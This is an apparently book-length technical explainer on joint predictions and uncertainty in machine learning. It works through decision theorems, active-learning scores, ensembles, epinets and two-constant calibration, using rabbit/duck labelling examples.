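| **Viewer of type 2** | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| **Marginal prediction** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the highest marginal predictions, so a service that ranks films one at a time will recommend those. A viewer of type 1 dislikes both with probability 0.27 × 0.5, or about 13%, and the same is true for type 2. Films 1 and 2 have lower marginal predictions, but every viewer almost certainly enjoys one of them. (The entries of 1.00 and 0.00 are rounded, and the chance that a viewer dislikes both is about 1 in 22,000.)

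Multiplying the marginals makes the better pair look worse. It gives a 25% chance that the viewer dislikes both Film 1 and Film 2, against about 15% for Films 3 and 4. The error comes from treating the two reactions as independent, when a viewer who dislikes Film 1 almost certainly enjoys Film 2. The covariance between enjoying the two films is about −0.25. A sound model can produce a negative covariance here because the labels belong to two different inputs, and a viewer type can make one label more likely and the other less likely.

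If the service instead wanted to maximise the expected number of films the viewer enjoys, the marginal predictions would lead to the right choice. On average, the viewer would enjoy 1.23 films if shown Films 3 and 4, and 1 if shown Films 1 and 2. The viewers, films and predictions are the same in both versions, so whether the service needs the joint prediction depends on the payoff.

### Decisions no better than guessing

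In the film example, ignoring the joint prediction makes the outcome about 13 percentage points worse. Osband and colleagues prove in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that perfect marginal predictions can lead to decisions no better than random ones. In their first theorem, they construct such a decision problem for any number of labels. With two labels, it is a simple guessing game.

Two people label the same drawing. A player guesses both labels in advance and scores 1 if exactly one guess is right and 0 otherwise. Everyone would give this drawing the same label, but the player has not learned which, and considers "rabbit" and "duck" equally likely.

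| Guess for the two labels | Expected reward from the joint prediction | Expected reward from multiplied marginals |
|---|---|---|
| "rabbit", "rabbit" | 0 | 0.5 |
| "duck", "duck" | 0 | 0.5 |
| "rabbit", "duck" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "duck", "rabbit" | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone with the joint prediction knows that the labels will match, so they guess one of each and always earn 1. Someone who multiplies the marginals treats each guess as having an independent 0.5 chance of being right, so all four actions look equally good. Choosing among them at random earns 0.5 on average.

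In the general version, the labels are +1 or −1, an action is a list of guesses a₁, a₂ and so on, and the reward for τ labels y₁, y₂ and so on is:

reward = 1 − ((a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + a_τ y_τ)/τ)²

For even τ, the best action is to guess +1 for half of the labels and −1 for the other half, which earns 1. Random guessing earns 1 − 1/τ on average. The loss from guessing randomly is therefore 1/τ, which is largest with two labels, at 0.5, and falls to 0.1 with ten. The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are.

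### The guarantee for accurate joint predictions

The second theorem is a guarantee in the other direction: if a joint prediction is accurate enough, it leads to nearly optimal decisions whatever the reward. Accuracy here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let P be the joint prediction that exact Bayesian inference would make from the training data, and Q the model's joint prediction. Then:

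KL = the sum, over all combinations of labels, of P × ln(P/Q)

KL is the expected extra log loss from using Q instead of P. It is 0 if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the action and the labels in the joint prediction. Someone who chooses the best action according to Q then loses at most √(2·KL) in expected reward, compared with the best action according to P. The proof uses the total variation distance δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing P with Q changes the expected reward of any single action by at most δ. The rest takes three steps:

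1. The action that is best under P has an expected reward under Q that is at most δ lower.
2. The chosen action does at least as well as that one under Q, because Q is what the decision-maker used to choose it.
3. Going back from Q to P lowers the chosen action's expected reward by at most another δ.

The total loss is therefore at most 2δ. Pinsker's inequality bounds δ by √(KL/2), so the loss is at most √(2·KL). Wen and colleagues' printed proof omits the third step but allows 2δ for the first, so their bound is still correct.

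The guarantee is useful only when the KL is small. A KL of 0.005 nats limits the loss to 0.1, and limiting it to 0.01 requires a KL a hundred times smaller. Once the KL reaches 0.5 nats, the bound is at least 1, which guarantees nothing because rewards cannot differ by more than 1. In the guessing game, multiplying the marginals gives a KL of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so the bound is 1.18, while the actual loss is 0.5.

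A poor joint prediction doesn't always lead to a poor decision, either. Someone who only had to file the drawing under one word would decide just as well using the same multiplied marginals. The theorem limits the loss when KL is small, but it does not imply a loss when KL is large.

The guarantee also compares the decision only with what exact inference would recommend. If the inference starts from a bad assumption, such as an unsupported Beta(50, 50) belief, a model can match it perfectly and still lead to bad decisions for real people. The guarantee covers only as many labels as the joint prediction does, so an accurate prediction for pairs guarantees nothing about a decision that depends on ten labels.

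Repeated choices can require much longer joint predictions. Wen and colleagues study an agent that uses a version of Thompson sampling, which means drawing one plausible set of success rates from its beliefs and taking the option that is best under that set. The agent derives the rates from τ simulated outcomes for every option. If the KL of these simulations is at most ε on average, the agent's total expected loss over T turns with K options is at most:

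√(½ × K × T × ln K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) × T

The first term grows more slowly than the number of turns, so its contribution to the average loss per turn shrinks towards zero. The terms in brackets add a lasting loss per turn when simulations are too short or inaccurate. With ten options and pairs of outcomes, K/√(2τ) is 5, far more than an agent could lose in a turn. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 5,000 simulated outcomes per option. This is only an upper limit, so an agent may do well with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

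### Learning one label at a time

Joint information can matter even when we judge a learner only on its marginal predictions. Wen and colleagues consider a learner that receives labelled inputs one at a time and predicts each label before seeing it. It then updates a stored state using only the old state and the new example. Neural networks often learn this way because going through all past data at every step would be too slow.

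Suppose two such learners both predict 0.5 for the next label of a drawing. One started from a uniform belief and has seen no labels, while the other has seen 49 "rabbits" and 49 "ducks". If the next label is "rabbit", the first should move to 0.667 and the second to 0.505. The current prediction alone doesn't determine which update is correct. A learner also has to store something about how firm the prediction is, such as the number of labels seen, and a joint prediction contains this information.

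The theorem applies to a learner whose one-step predictions, from some moment until the end, have a total expected KL of at most ε nats relative to exact inference. The learner's state at that moment must contain all but at most ε nats of the information that the past data hold about the joint distribution of the remaining labels. A joint probability is the product of such one-step predictions, so a learner that makes all of them well has in effect made the joint prediction.

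For example, a learner that starts with a uniform belief and forgets the first label would predict 0.5 for the second, when it should predict 0.667 or 0.333 depending on the first. Forgetting raises its expected log loss by 0.057 nats, or 0.08 bits, which equals the mutual information between the two labels.

The result applies differently to someone who keeps all the data and retrains an ordinary classifier after each label. The stored data already contain the joint information, so the classifier doesn't need to contain it. The theorem also assumes that predictions don't influence which data arrive next. Wen and colleagues conjecture that similar results hold when predictions do have this influence.

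Updating a model through its joint prediction could make retraining unnecessary, but only if the joint prediction is good. In 2022, Kirsch and colleagues tested this on a network that classified handwritten digits. They made thousands of variants of the network by switching off random units, then gave more weight to the variants that had predicted the labels of five new examples well. When the five examples were especially informative, reweighting lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average, while retraining on the same examples raised it by 2.0. With random examples, reweighting made no difference and retraining added 1.8 points.

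Since then, Mittal and colleagues have had more success with transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers to predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. Simulating many future observations led to better decisions than predicting one step ahead, both in bandit problems (repeated choices like those with the coins) and in choosing which data to label. These tests used synthetic data, so the researchers knew how the observations were generated.

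### Choosing which data to label

Choosing which inputs to label is a decision of the second kind, where the benefit is what one learns. The simple rule of labelling the inputs whose marginal predictions have the highest entropy can waste labels, because entropy does not separate uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that it would not. In a medical example from Mittal and colleagues, the rule selects patients whose outcome is inherently uncertain for testing, when it should select patients about whom the data provide little information.

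BALD measures the information that a label and the model's parameters share. It is the entropy of the model's prediction minus the uncertainty expected to remain if the parameters were known. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports experiments in which selecting labels with BALD worked better than selecting them with entropy, although entropy better estimated how far uncertainty would eventually fall. The paper suggests that BALD is useful because it tracks what the model will learn from the next label, which matters more than the eventual fall when one can acquire only a few labels.

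The advantage can be large when epistemic uncertainty is measured without error. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) describes an experiment on a low-resolution version of ImageNet in which the researchers could calculate it exactly. Choosing images to label by their epistemic uncertainty took 47.8% fewer labels than choosing by entropy to reach the same intermediate performance. Nobody has exact values for real data, so this result is closer to a best case than to what a practitioner should expect.

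With estimated values, the benefit depends on how noisy the labels are. *Decoupled PFNs* (2026) tests networks that predict a number and report uncertainty about the underlying function separately from noise. On five real datasets, choosing data by uncertainty about the function alone consistently gave better results than choosing by total uncertainty. Across all the paper's experiments, the gain was largest with substantial noise and smaller with little noise, because the two measures then rank inputs similarly.

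*probly* reports the opposite for classification, where total uncertainty consistently outperformed epistemic uncertainty. The best methods were calibration methods that can express only aleatoric uncertainty. The suggested explanation is that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between two classes, where a label is also informative about many neighbouring inputs. The gap was large on one tabular dataset but less clear on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose labels are rarely ambiguous. The quality of the estimates may also have contributed to the gap, because choosing which inputs to label with a noisy estimate of epistemic uncertainty can give worse results than choosing them with an accurate estimate of total uncertainty.

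Some of the disagreement may come from measuring the wrong kind of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the two members of an ensemble give "rabbit" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 for one drawing, and 0.45 and 0.55 for another. The variance is nine times larger for the first drawing, but both members would classify it as a rabbit, while they would classify the second drawing differently. If the goal is to classify drawings correctly, finding out which member is right can change the decision only for the second drawing.

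*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) tests a measure built on this idea. The measure is the expected drop in the error rate from learning which plausible prediction is right, so it is zero when all plausible predictions agree on the most likely label. It is 0 for the first drawing and 0.05 for the second. Using it required the fewest labels on every dataset shown. This fits the advice in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* to derive the measure of uncertainty from the final decision and its loss. Entropy follows from log loss and variance from squared error, so neither is the natural choice when only the number of wrong answers matters.

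Joint predictions across different inputs matter when choosing a batch of inputs to label. The ten inputs with the highest individual scores may be near-copies of one another, in which case labelling all ten teaches the model little more than labelling one. BatchBALD, published in 2019, addresses this by measuring how much information the labels in a batch provide together. But Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025), in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, show a simple problem in which BatchBALD chooses the same noisy point twice.

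The arithmetic for a single drawing shows how this can happen. Under a uniform belief, one label provides 0.28 bits about θ. Two labels for the same drawing provide 0.56 bits minus the 0.08 bits they share, or 0.48 bits. Repetition loses only the shared information, which is small when labels are noisy. A second label for that drawing is informative about its label rate, but a label for another drawing may improve the model more overall.

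Ober and colleagues instead use the covariance between the model's predicted probabilities for different inputs. For two inputs, their score increases with Var(θ₁) × Var(θ₂) − Cov(θ₁, θ₂)², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two label rates. If both inputs are the same drawing, the two terms cancel and the pair gets the lowest possible score. On CIFAR-10, the method was slightly more accurate than BatchBALD when choosing one image at a time. For larger batches, it was more accurate and also much faster, because the number of label combinations BatchBALD has to consider grows exponentially with batch size.

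Before choosing which inputs to label, one can ask whether more labels are worth collecting. *JUCAL* recommends adding up the estimated epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately over a set of new inputs. If the epistemic total is larger, it is better to collect more labelled examples. If the aleatoric total is larger, it may be better to record more features of each example, if there are promising ones to add.

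## Getting a joint prediction from an ensemble

An ensemble can provide a joint prediction even though each of its members gives only marginal ones. The calculation works for any ensemble whose members output probabilities, and it needs no further training. For two labels of the same drawing, it has three steps:

1. Run every member on the drawing and note the probabilities it gives to "rabbit" and "duck".
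2. Within each member, multiply these probabilities to get one for each pair of labels.
3. Average the results for each pair over all the members.

Suppose an ensemble has four members, A to D, which give "rabbit" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Member | "Rabbit" | Two "rabbits" | "Rabbit", then "duck" | "Duck", then "rabbit" | Two "ducks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
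| B | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.35** | **0.15** | **0.15** | **0.35** |

The bottom row contains the marginal prediction of 0.5 and the joint prediction. The probability that the second label is "rabbit" is 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.70 if the first is "rabbit" and 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.30 if the first is "duck". One label would therefore move this ensemble's prediction up or down by 0.2.

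Multiplication has to come before averaging. Each member's output is one estimate of the label rate, so multiplying is correct within a member. Averaging the products then accounts for uncertainty about which member is right. Averaging first and then multiplying gives 0.25 for every pair, which is the table for an evenly split public. This lowers the probability of two "rabbits" by 0.10, the variance of the members' probabilities. A joint prediction therefore requires saving each member's output.

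Replacing each member's probabilities with its most likely label causes the opposite error. A and B then give "rabbit" a probability of 1, and C and D do the same for "duck", which raises the conditional prediction from 0.70 to 1. *JUCAL* mentions a textbook method that uses only these labels and therefore captures mainly epistemic uncertainty.

### What a label does to the members

Applying Bayes' rule to the ensemble members also gives the conditional prediction of 0.70. Each member starts with a weight of 0.25. After a "rabbit" label, each member's weight becomes proportional to the probability it gave to "rabbit", so the weights are now 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. The new weighted average is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.70.

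If we repeat the update, the prediction is 0.79 after two "rabbits" and 0.885 after ten. Even if everyone in fact says "rabbit", the prediction can never exceed 0.9, because none of the ensemble's few members gives a higher probability.

The result is worse if people are evenly split, because no member gives 0.5. Each extra "rabbit" multiplies the weight of B relative to C by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. Among a hundred labels from an evenly split public, one answer will typically lead the other by about ten. That lead favours B over C, or C over B, by nearly 5,000 to 1. The ensemble would then confidently predict about 0.7 or 0.3, although its original average of 0.5 was correct. Four members may be enough to estimate how one label will change the prediction, but they predict long runs of labels poorly.

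The same calculation works for labels of different drawings. Osband and colleagues give the general formula:

P(a combination of labels) = the average over members of (the member's probability for label 1 × its probability for label 2 × …)

For two drawings, each product must use the same member's probabilities for both. Suppose the four members also give probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 for another drawing, but not necessarily in that order.

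| "Rabbit" probabilities from A, B, C and D for the other drawing | Both are "rabbit" | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

Each drawing has the same mean and variance in every row, but a "rabbit" label for the original drawing raises the prediction for the other drawing to 0.70, leaves it at 0.5 or lowers it to 0.30, depending on the row. Storing a mean and a variance for each drawing is therefore enough to predict two labels of the same drawing jointly, but not two labels of different drawings.

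### Splitting the entropy

People who use ensembles often report their uncertainty as entropy instead of as a conditional prediction. Stefan Depeweg and colleagues proposed the usual split in 2017, and *JUCAL* sets it out for ensembles:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the members' own entropies.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between these two numbers.

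The four members' average prediction is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. A prediction of 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and a prediction of 0.7 or 0.3 has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The four entropies average 0.675 bits, which leaves 0.325 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

| Members' probabilities for "rabbit" | Two "rabbits" | "Rabbit" after a "rabbit" | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
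|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

BALD measures the epistemic part, with the ensemble members as the possible models. For the four members, this part is 0.325 bits, but observing one label reduces uncertainty about the next by only 0.119 bits. After the first label, the prediction is 0.70 or 0.30, so the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.881 bits.

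Ensembles with the same conditional prediction can differ in epistemic uncertainty. Five members that predict 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same mean (0.5) and variance (0.10) as the four members, so both ensembles give the same table for two labels. But the five members have an average entropy of 0.6 bits and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.4 bits.

High values of the epistemic part can be misleading. Many neural networks extend trends in their training data almost linearly when the input is very unusual, which pushes their probabilities towards 0 or 1. An ensemble can then give 1, 1, 0 and 0 for a drawing unlike anything in its training data. Taken literally, these predictions mean that people certainly agree about the drawing, but the training data provide no evidence of that. *JUCAL* recommends treating any value above that of a uniform belief as simply "high". With two labels, a uniform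 belief gives 0.28 bits, so the four-member example counts as high too.

### Why disagreement can stand for ignorance

The calculation assumes that the members' predictions are a fair sample of the label rates that are still plausible. Whether this is true depends on how the ensemble was built. Four copies of one network, for example, would agree no matter how little the network had learned.

Bayesian inference provides the clearest justification. It starts with a probability distribution over possible networks, called the prior, and gives more weight to those that predicted the training labels well, which produces the posterior. If the prior was reasonable and the members are random draws from the posterior, the share of members that give a certain prediction estimates the probability that it is right. Computing the posterior exactly is impractical for large networks, so researchers make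 members differ using methods that take less computation.

The neural networks in a deep ensemble train on the same data, but each starts with different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. They should reach similar predictions if there is plenty of data, but some of their initial differences may remain if data is sparse. These remaining differences are not guaranteed to match the differences between samples from a posterior.

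**Resampled data.** The bootstrap gives each member its own random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. Members then disagree where the prediction depends on a few labels. But resampling can't add an answer that is missing from the data. Suppose a drawing has three labels, all "rabbit", and each member outputs the share of "rabbit" labels for that drawing in its sample. Every member whose sample includes the drawing will output 1, whereas someone who started with a uniform belief would predict "rabbit" with probability 0.8 after the same three labels.

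**Fixed random prior functions.** Each ensemble member is the sum of two networks. One, called the prior function, has random weights that never change. Training adjusts the other so that the sum fits the data. The prior functions keep the members' predictions different until there is enough data to bring them together.

A classifier usually calculates a score for each label and then turns the scores into probabilities. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. This difference is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the "rabbit" probability to the "duck" probability, and it is 0 for an even split. Suppose the four members' prior functions contribute log-odds of 2.20, 0.85, −0.85 and −2.20, and their trainable networks start at 0. The members then begin with "rabbit" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

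If many people label the drawing and split evenly, the trainable networks learn to contribute about −2.20, −0.85, 0.85 and 2.20. These values cancel the prior functions, so every member outputs about 0.5, and the conditional prediction falls from 0.70 to 0.5. If everyone says "rabbit", all four members' outputs move towards 1. For a drawing unlike any in the training data, training does little to make the trainable networks cancel the prior functions, so the disagreement remains.

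In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues compared otherwise identical ensembles with and without prior functions. The marginal predictions were of similar quality, but prior functions greatly improved the joint predictions when training data were scarce, and the advantage grew with the number of labels predicted together. The designer still has to choose the size of the prior functions, because the members will be too alike from the start if they are too small and will disagree about drawings that resemble familiar ones if they are too large.

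### How an epinet is built

Training dozens of large networks is expensive, and the epinet avoids this by varying the output of a single one. In the version that Osband and colleagues describe, a prediction takes six steps:

1. The base network, an ordinary classifier, processes the drawing and outputs a score for each label.
2. The epinet receives some of the base network's internal values, called features, usually those of its last hidden layer. In some versions it also receives the drawing itself.
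3. A random number generator draws an index, which is a list of numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1).
4. The trained part of the epinet, a small network, takes the features and the index and outputs an adjustment to each score.
5. The fixed prior part, whose weights never change, produces another adjustment that depends on the same index. One design uses a small random network for each number in the index, multiplies each network's output by its number and adds up the results.
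6. The base scores and both adjustments are added together, and the usual formula converts the totals into probabilities.

The joint prediction comes from the same calculation as before, with many random indices in place of the ensemble members. All the label probabilities in a product must use the same index, or the joint prediction loses the dependence between the labels.

Suppose the index is a single number z, the base network gives both labels equal scores, and the two adjustments together add 2z to the log-odds of "rabbit". An index of 1 gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.88, an index of 0 gives 0.5 and an index of −1 gives 0.12. Over the distribution of z, this probability has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of about 0.10. This epinet gives nearly the same joint prediction as the four-member ensemble: the probability of two "rabbits" is about 0.35, and the probability of a second "rabbit"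 after a first is about 0.70. But the epinet's possible label rates cover the whole range between 0 and 1, so its prediction can rise above 0.9 after a long run of "rabbits".

An epinet saves computation because the base network runs only once per drawing, and only the epinet has to run again for each further index. For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues attached an epinet to a trained network whose weights they kept fixed. The index had 30 numbers, and the epinet's trained part had one hidden layer of 50 units. Its prior part combined a network of the same design with small random networks that processed the image directly.

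When the base network and epinet are trained together, the training procedure treats the features that the epinet receives as constants when calculating the epinet's adjustments, so the epinet's errors do not change those features. Osband and colleagues found that this more reliably produced models that performed well on new data.

### How training on single labels can produce joint predictions

An epinet can be trained without pairs of labels. For each example and randomly sampled index, the training loss is the ordinary log loss on one label plus a penalty for large weights. With enough labels, every index gives roughly the same prediction for a drawing, the one with the lowest expected loss. The variation should mostly disappear in this case because there is little left to learn.

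With few labels, the fixed prior part makes predictions differ between indices. The trained part could cancel the prior part everywhere, but doing so increases the penalty, so training favors cancellation only where it makes the predictions fit the data better. After training, predictions therefore differ between indices mainly where the data allow more than one prediction.

Osband and colleagues prove that such training can reproduce exact Bayesian inference for one simple class of problems, in which the outputs are numbers, the true function is linear and the measurement errors are Gaussian. Training uses squared-error loss and adds to each training value a random disturbance that varies with the index. As the number of entries in the index grows, the distribution of the epinet's predictions approaches the exact posterior.

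Estimating a single number shows why this works. Suppose the prior belief about the number has mean 0 and variance 1, and N measurements each have an independent error with variance 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean equal to the sum of the measurements divided by N + 1, and a posterior variance of 1/(N + 1).

For a given index, the fixed part provides a random starting value with variance 1, and each measurement gets its own random disturbance, also with variance 1. Training looks for an estimate that is close to the disturbed measurements without moving far from the starting value. The best compromise is:

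estimate = (sum of the disturbed measurements + starting value) ÷ (N + 1)

The numerator's variance across indices is N + 1, because it contains N + 1 independent random terms, each with variance 1. Dividing the numerator by N + 1 divides its variance by (N + 1)², which leaves 1/(N + 1). This equals the posterior variance, even though the loss scored only one measurement at a time.

The calculation also shows that both sources of randomness are necessary. After three measurements, the correct variance is 0.25, of which the disturbances provide 3/16 and the starting value 1/16. The epinet's variance would therefore be only a quarter of the correct value without the disturbances. Removing the fixed part instead would leave three quarters of the correct variance after three measurements, but the variance before the first measurement would be 0 when it should be 1.

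Osband and colleagues call the theorem a "sanity check", and its conditions are much narrower than those in which people use epinets. It does not cover classification or networks that learn nonlinear functions, and it assumes that the designer knows the variances of the prior and the noise. Their classification experiments used ordinary log loss without disturbing the labels. That matters less if identical images nearly always get the same label, as in ImageNet, because a few clean labels leave little uncertainty to represent. For drawings on which people disagree, leaving the labels undisturbed could produce too little variation. Osband and colleagues recommend randomly ignoring some training examples for each index when the amount of label noise varies between inputs.

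### Too few members, or members too alike

The variance among the members of a small ensemble tends to be too low because it is measured from their own average. If the members are independent draws from a larger set of plausible models, the variance among M members is, on average, (M − 1)/M of the variance in the full set. The share is 50% for two members, 75% for four, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Little of this error remains after ten members, which is consistent with the finding in *The Neural Testbed* that adding more members brought no improvement larger than the margin of error.

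Johnson and colleagues corrected for this in an ensemble of eight by dividing the sum of squared differences from the mean by 7 instead of 8. For the four members, dividing by 3 instead of 4 raises the variance from 0.10 to 0.133 and the conditional prediction from 0.70 to 0.77. If these four members are the only possibilities, 0.70 is right, but 0.77 is a better estimate if they are a sample from many possible members.

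The correction is right only on average and can give impossible results for a single drawing. If four members output 1, 1, 0 and 0, the corrected variance is 0.333. That is above 0.25, the maximum for a mean of 0.5, and would make the conditional prediction 1.17. In such cases one has to cap the variance at its maximum.

Adding members does not help if the method makes them all too similar. Suppose four members output 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 for a drawing that everyone calls a rabbit. The conditional prediction is 0.5005, about what it would be if people were known to be evenly split. A thousand more members made in the same way would only give a more precise estimate of the misleadingly small variance among members.

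Ensemble members can be similar for many reasons. According to *JUCAL*, training each member on a bootstrap sample usually makes an ensemble more diverse than training every member on all the data. The learning rate, the batch size and the penalty on large weights also affect diversity, but people usually choose these settings without considering it. Too strong a penalty typically makes an ensemble overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty, because the members all predict close to an even split and therefore agree with each other.

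Adding a few real labels for some drawings and retraining the ensemble can reveal the problem. If the predictions move much further than the conditional predictions implied, the members were probably too alike. An easier check is to train one ensemble on a small part of the data and another on all of it. The epistemic part should be smaller with more data, while the aleatoric part should show no consistent trend. *JUCAL* reports this comparison for six text datasets, using 10% and 100% of the training data. After calibration, the epistemic part fell on all six with ensembles of 50 and on five of the six with ensembles of 5. This shows that the estimates move in the right direction, but not that they are the right size.

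### When every member makes the same mistake

The members of an ensemble can also agree because they are all wrong in the same way. Johnson and colleagues demonstrated this with a problem in which the input is a single number, x, and the label is 0 or 1. They chose a formula in which the true label rate changes very rapidly near x = 0 and more slowly elsewhere. They drew 25,000 inputs with two labels each and trained eight networks from different starting points.

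The networks failed to learn the rapid changes near 0, but their predictions there were similar, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. In the researchers' formula, the true rate of label 1 near 0 swings between about 0.40 and 0.99, and each full swing takes up only about 0.05 units of x. A network that smooths over the swings will predict their average, about 0.70, even where the true rate is close to 0.40 or 0.99. If all eight networks do so, the conditional prediction is also 0.70, as if people were known to choose 1 in 70% of cases.

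The true variance of the rate around this average is about 0.043, so the correct conditional prediction for a model that cannot distinguish these inputs is about 0.76. Members that agree on 0.70 also underestimate how often two labels for the same input match. They give a match a 58% chance, but about 66% of real pairs would match.

Ordinary calibration tests do not reveal the problem. Johnson and colleagues grouped inputs by their predicted probability and found that the predictions were close to the observed frequencies for every method they tested. A prediction of 0.70 can pass this test even if the rate is 0.99 for some inputs in the group and 0.40 for others, as with the two coins of opposite bias.

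A Gaussian process classifier, which is a Bayesian method, gave the same false confidence. It starts with an assumption about how quickly the label rate changes with x. This assumption did not fit the rapid changes near 0, and with many data points the classifier became confident in a wrong curve. Assuming faster changes improved the fit but did not remove the error, and the classifier's variance was not a good guide to where it was wrong. Bayesian inference assigns probability only to the functions its assumptions allow, and more data can concentrate that probability on the best one even if none is correct.

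In effect, the ensemble counts its members' shared error as aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* acknowledges this but argues that the inconsistency vanishes with sufficiently flexible models, because large enough neural networks can approximate almost any function. That result guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Johnson and colleagues expect even the largest models to underfit for some inputs. Their demonstration suggests that agreement within an ensemble is good evidence that more data would not change this kind of model's predictions much, but weak evidence that the predictions match the true label rates.

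### Correcting the scale of the disagreement

Members can disagree about the right drawings but by too much or too little. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant called the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves predictions towards an even split, and one below 1 moves them away from it. Scaling the ensemble's average prediction gives all drawings with the same average the same correction, whether or not the members agree about them.

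Published in February 2026, *JUCAL* uses two constants so that one can raise epistemic uncertainty while lowering aleatoric uncertainty, or the reverse. The method has four steps:

1. Divide every member's scores by a constant, c₁. A value above 1 makes each member less certain.
2. Calculate the members' average score for each label, and multiply each member's distance from this average by another constant, c₂. A value above 1 increases disagreement.
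3. Convert the new scores into probabilities and average these over the members.
4. Repeat with many pairs of constants, and keep the pair that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples that were not used to train the members.

Two drawings with the same average prediction illustrate the effect c₂ can have. For the first drawing, both members give "rabbit" 0.7. For the second, one member gives it 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. The table shows the result of applying each correction separately.

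| Correction | Members agree on 0.7 | Members give 0.9 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average prediction scaled with temperature 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| c₁ = 2, c₂ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Suppose "rabbit" is the label for 70% of the drawings on which members agree at 0.7, but for only 61% of those on which they disagree like this. Setting c₂ to 2 then corrects the predictions for the second group without harming those for the first, which no single temperature could do. This also explains how *JUCAL* can learn about disagreement from drawings with only one label each.

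The method can also reveal disagreement that is hard to see in the members' probabilities. Log-odds of 4 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.98 and 0.9997, so the members appear to agree. Setting c₂ to 3 triples each member's distance from the average of 6, which moves the log-odds to 0 and 12 and the probabilities to 0.5 and almost 1. This matters for unusual inputs, where the members' log-odds may move further apart while their probabilities all approach 0 or all approach 1.

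*JUCAL* tests the method on six text-classification datasets, using ensembles chosen from a large collection of fine-tuned language models. These are the log losses after training on the full datasets:

| Dataset | 50 members, no correction | 50 members, one temperature | 50 members, *JUCAL* | 5 members, *JUCAL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| News | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.142 | 0.148 |
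| SST-2 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.109 | 0.114 |
| SetFit | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Tweet | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.468 | 0.477 |
| IMDB | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.098 | 0.101 |

With 50 members, the two constants reduced log loss by 2% to 13% compared with a single temperature. Five members with *JUCAL* did better than 50 with a single temperature on four of the six datasets, using about a tenth of the compute to make predictions. The benefit was less consistent when the members had trained on only 10% of the data. With 50 members, *JUCAL* then reduced log loss by about 1% to 12% on four datasets and made practically no difference on Tweet and IMDB. Five members with *JUCAL* did better than 50 with a single temperature only on DBpedia.

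Two related methods appeared in 2025. CLEAR, by Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, also uses two constants, but for predicting numbers. It scales the widths due to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately, then adds them to get a range of likely values. *JUCAL* reports that CLEAR outperformed recent alternatives across 17 datasets. Agarwal and colleagues trained each member of an ensemble on a bootstrap sample and calibrated with the examples left out of that sample, which meant they didn't need to set data aside. Their method has only one constant, so it cannot correct an imbalance between the two kinds of uncertainty.

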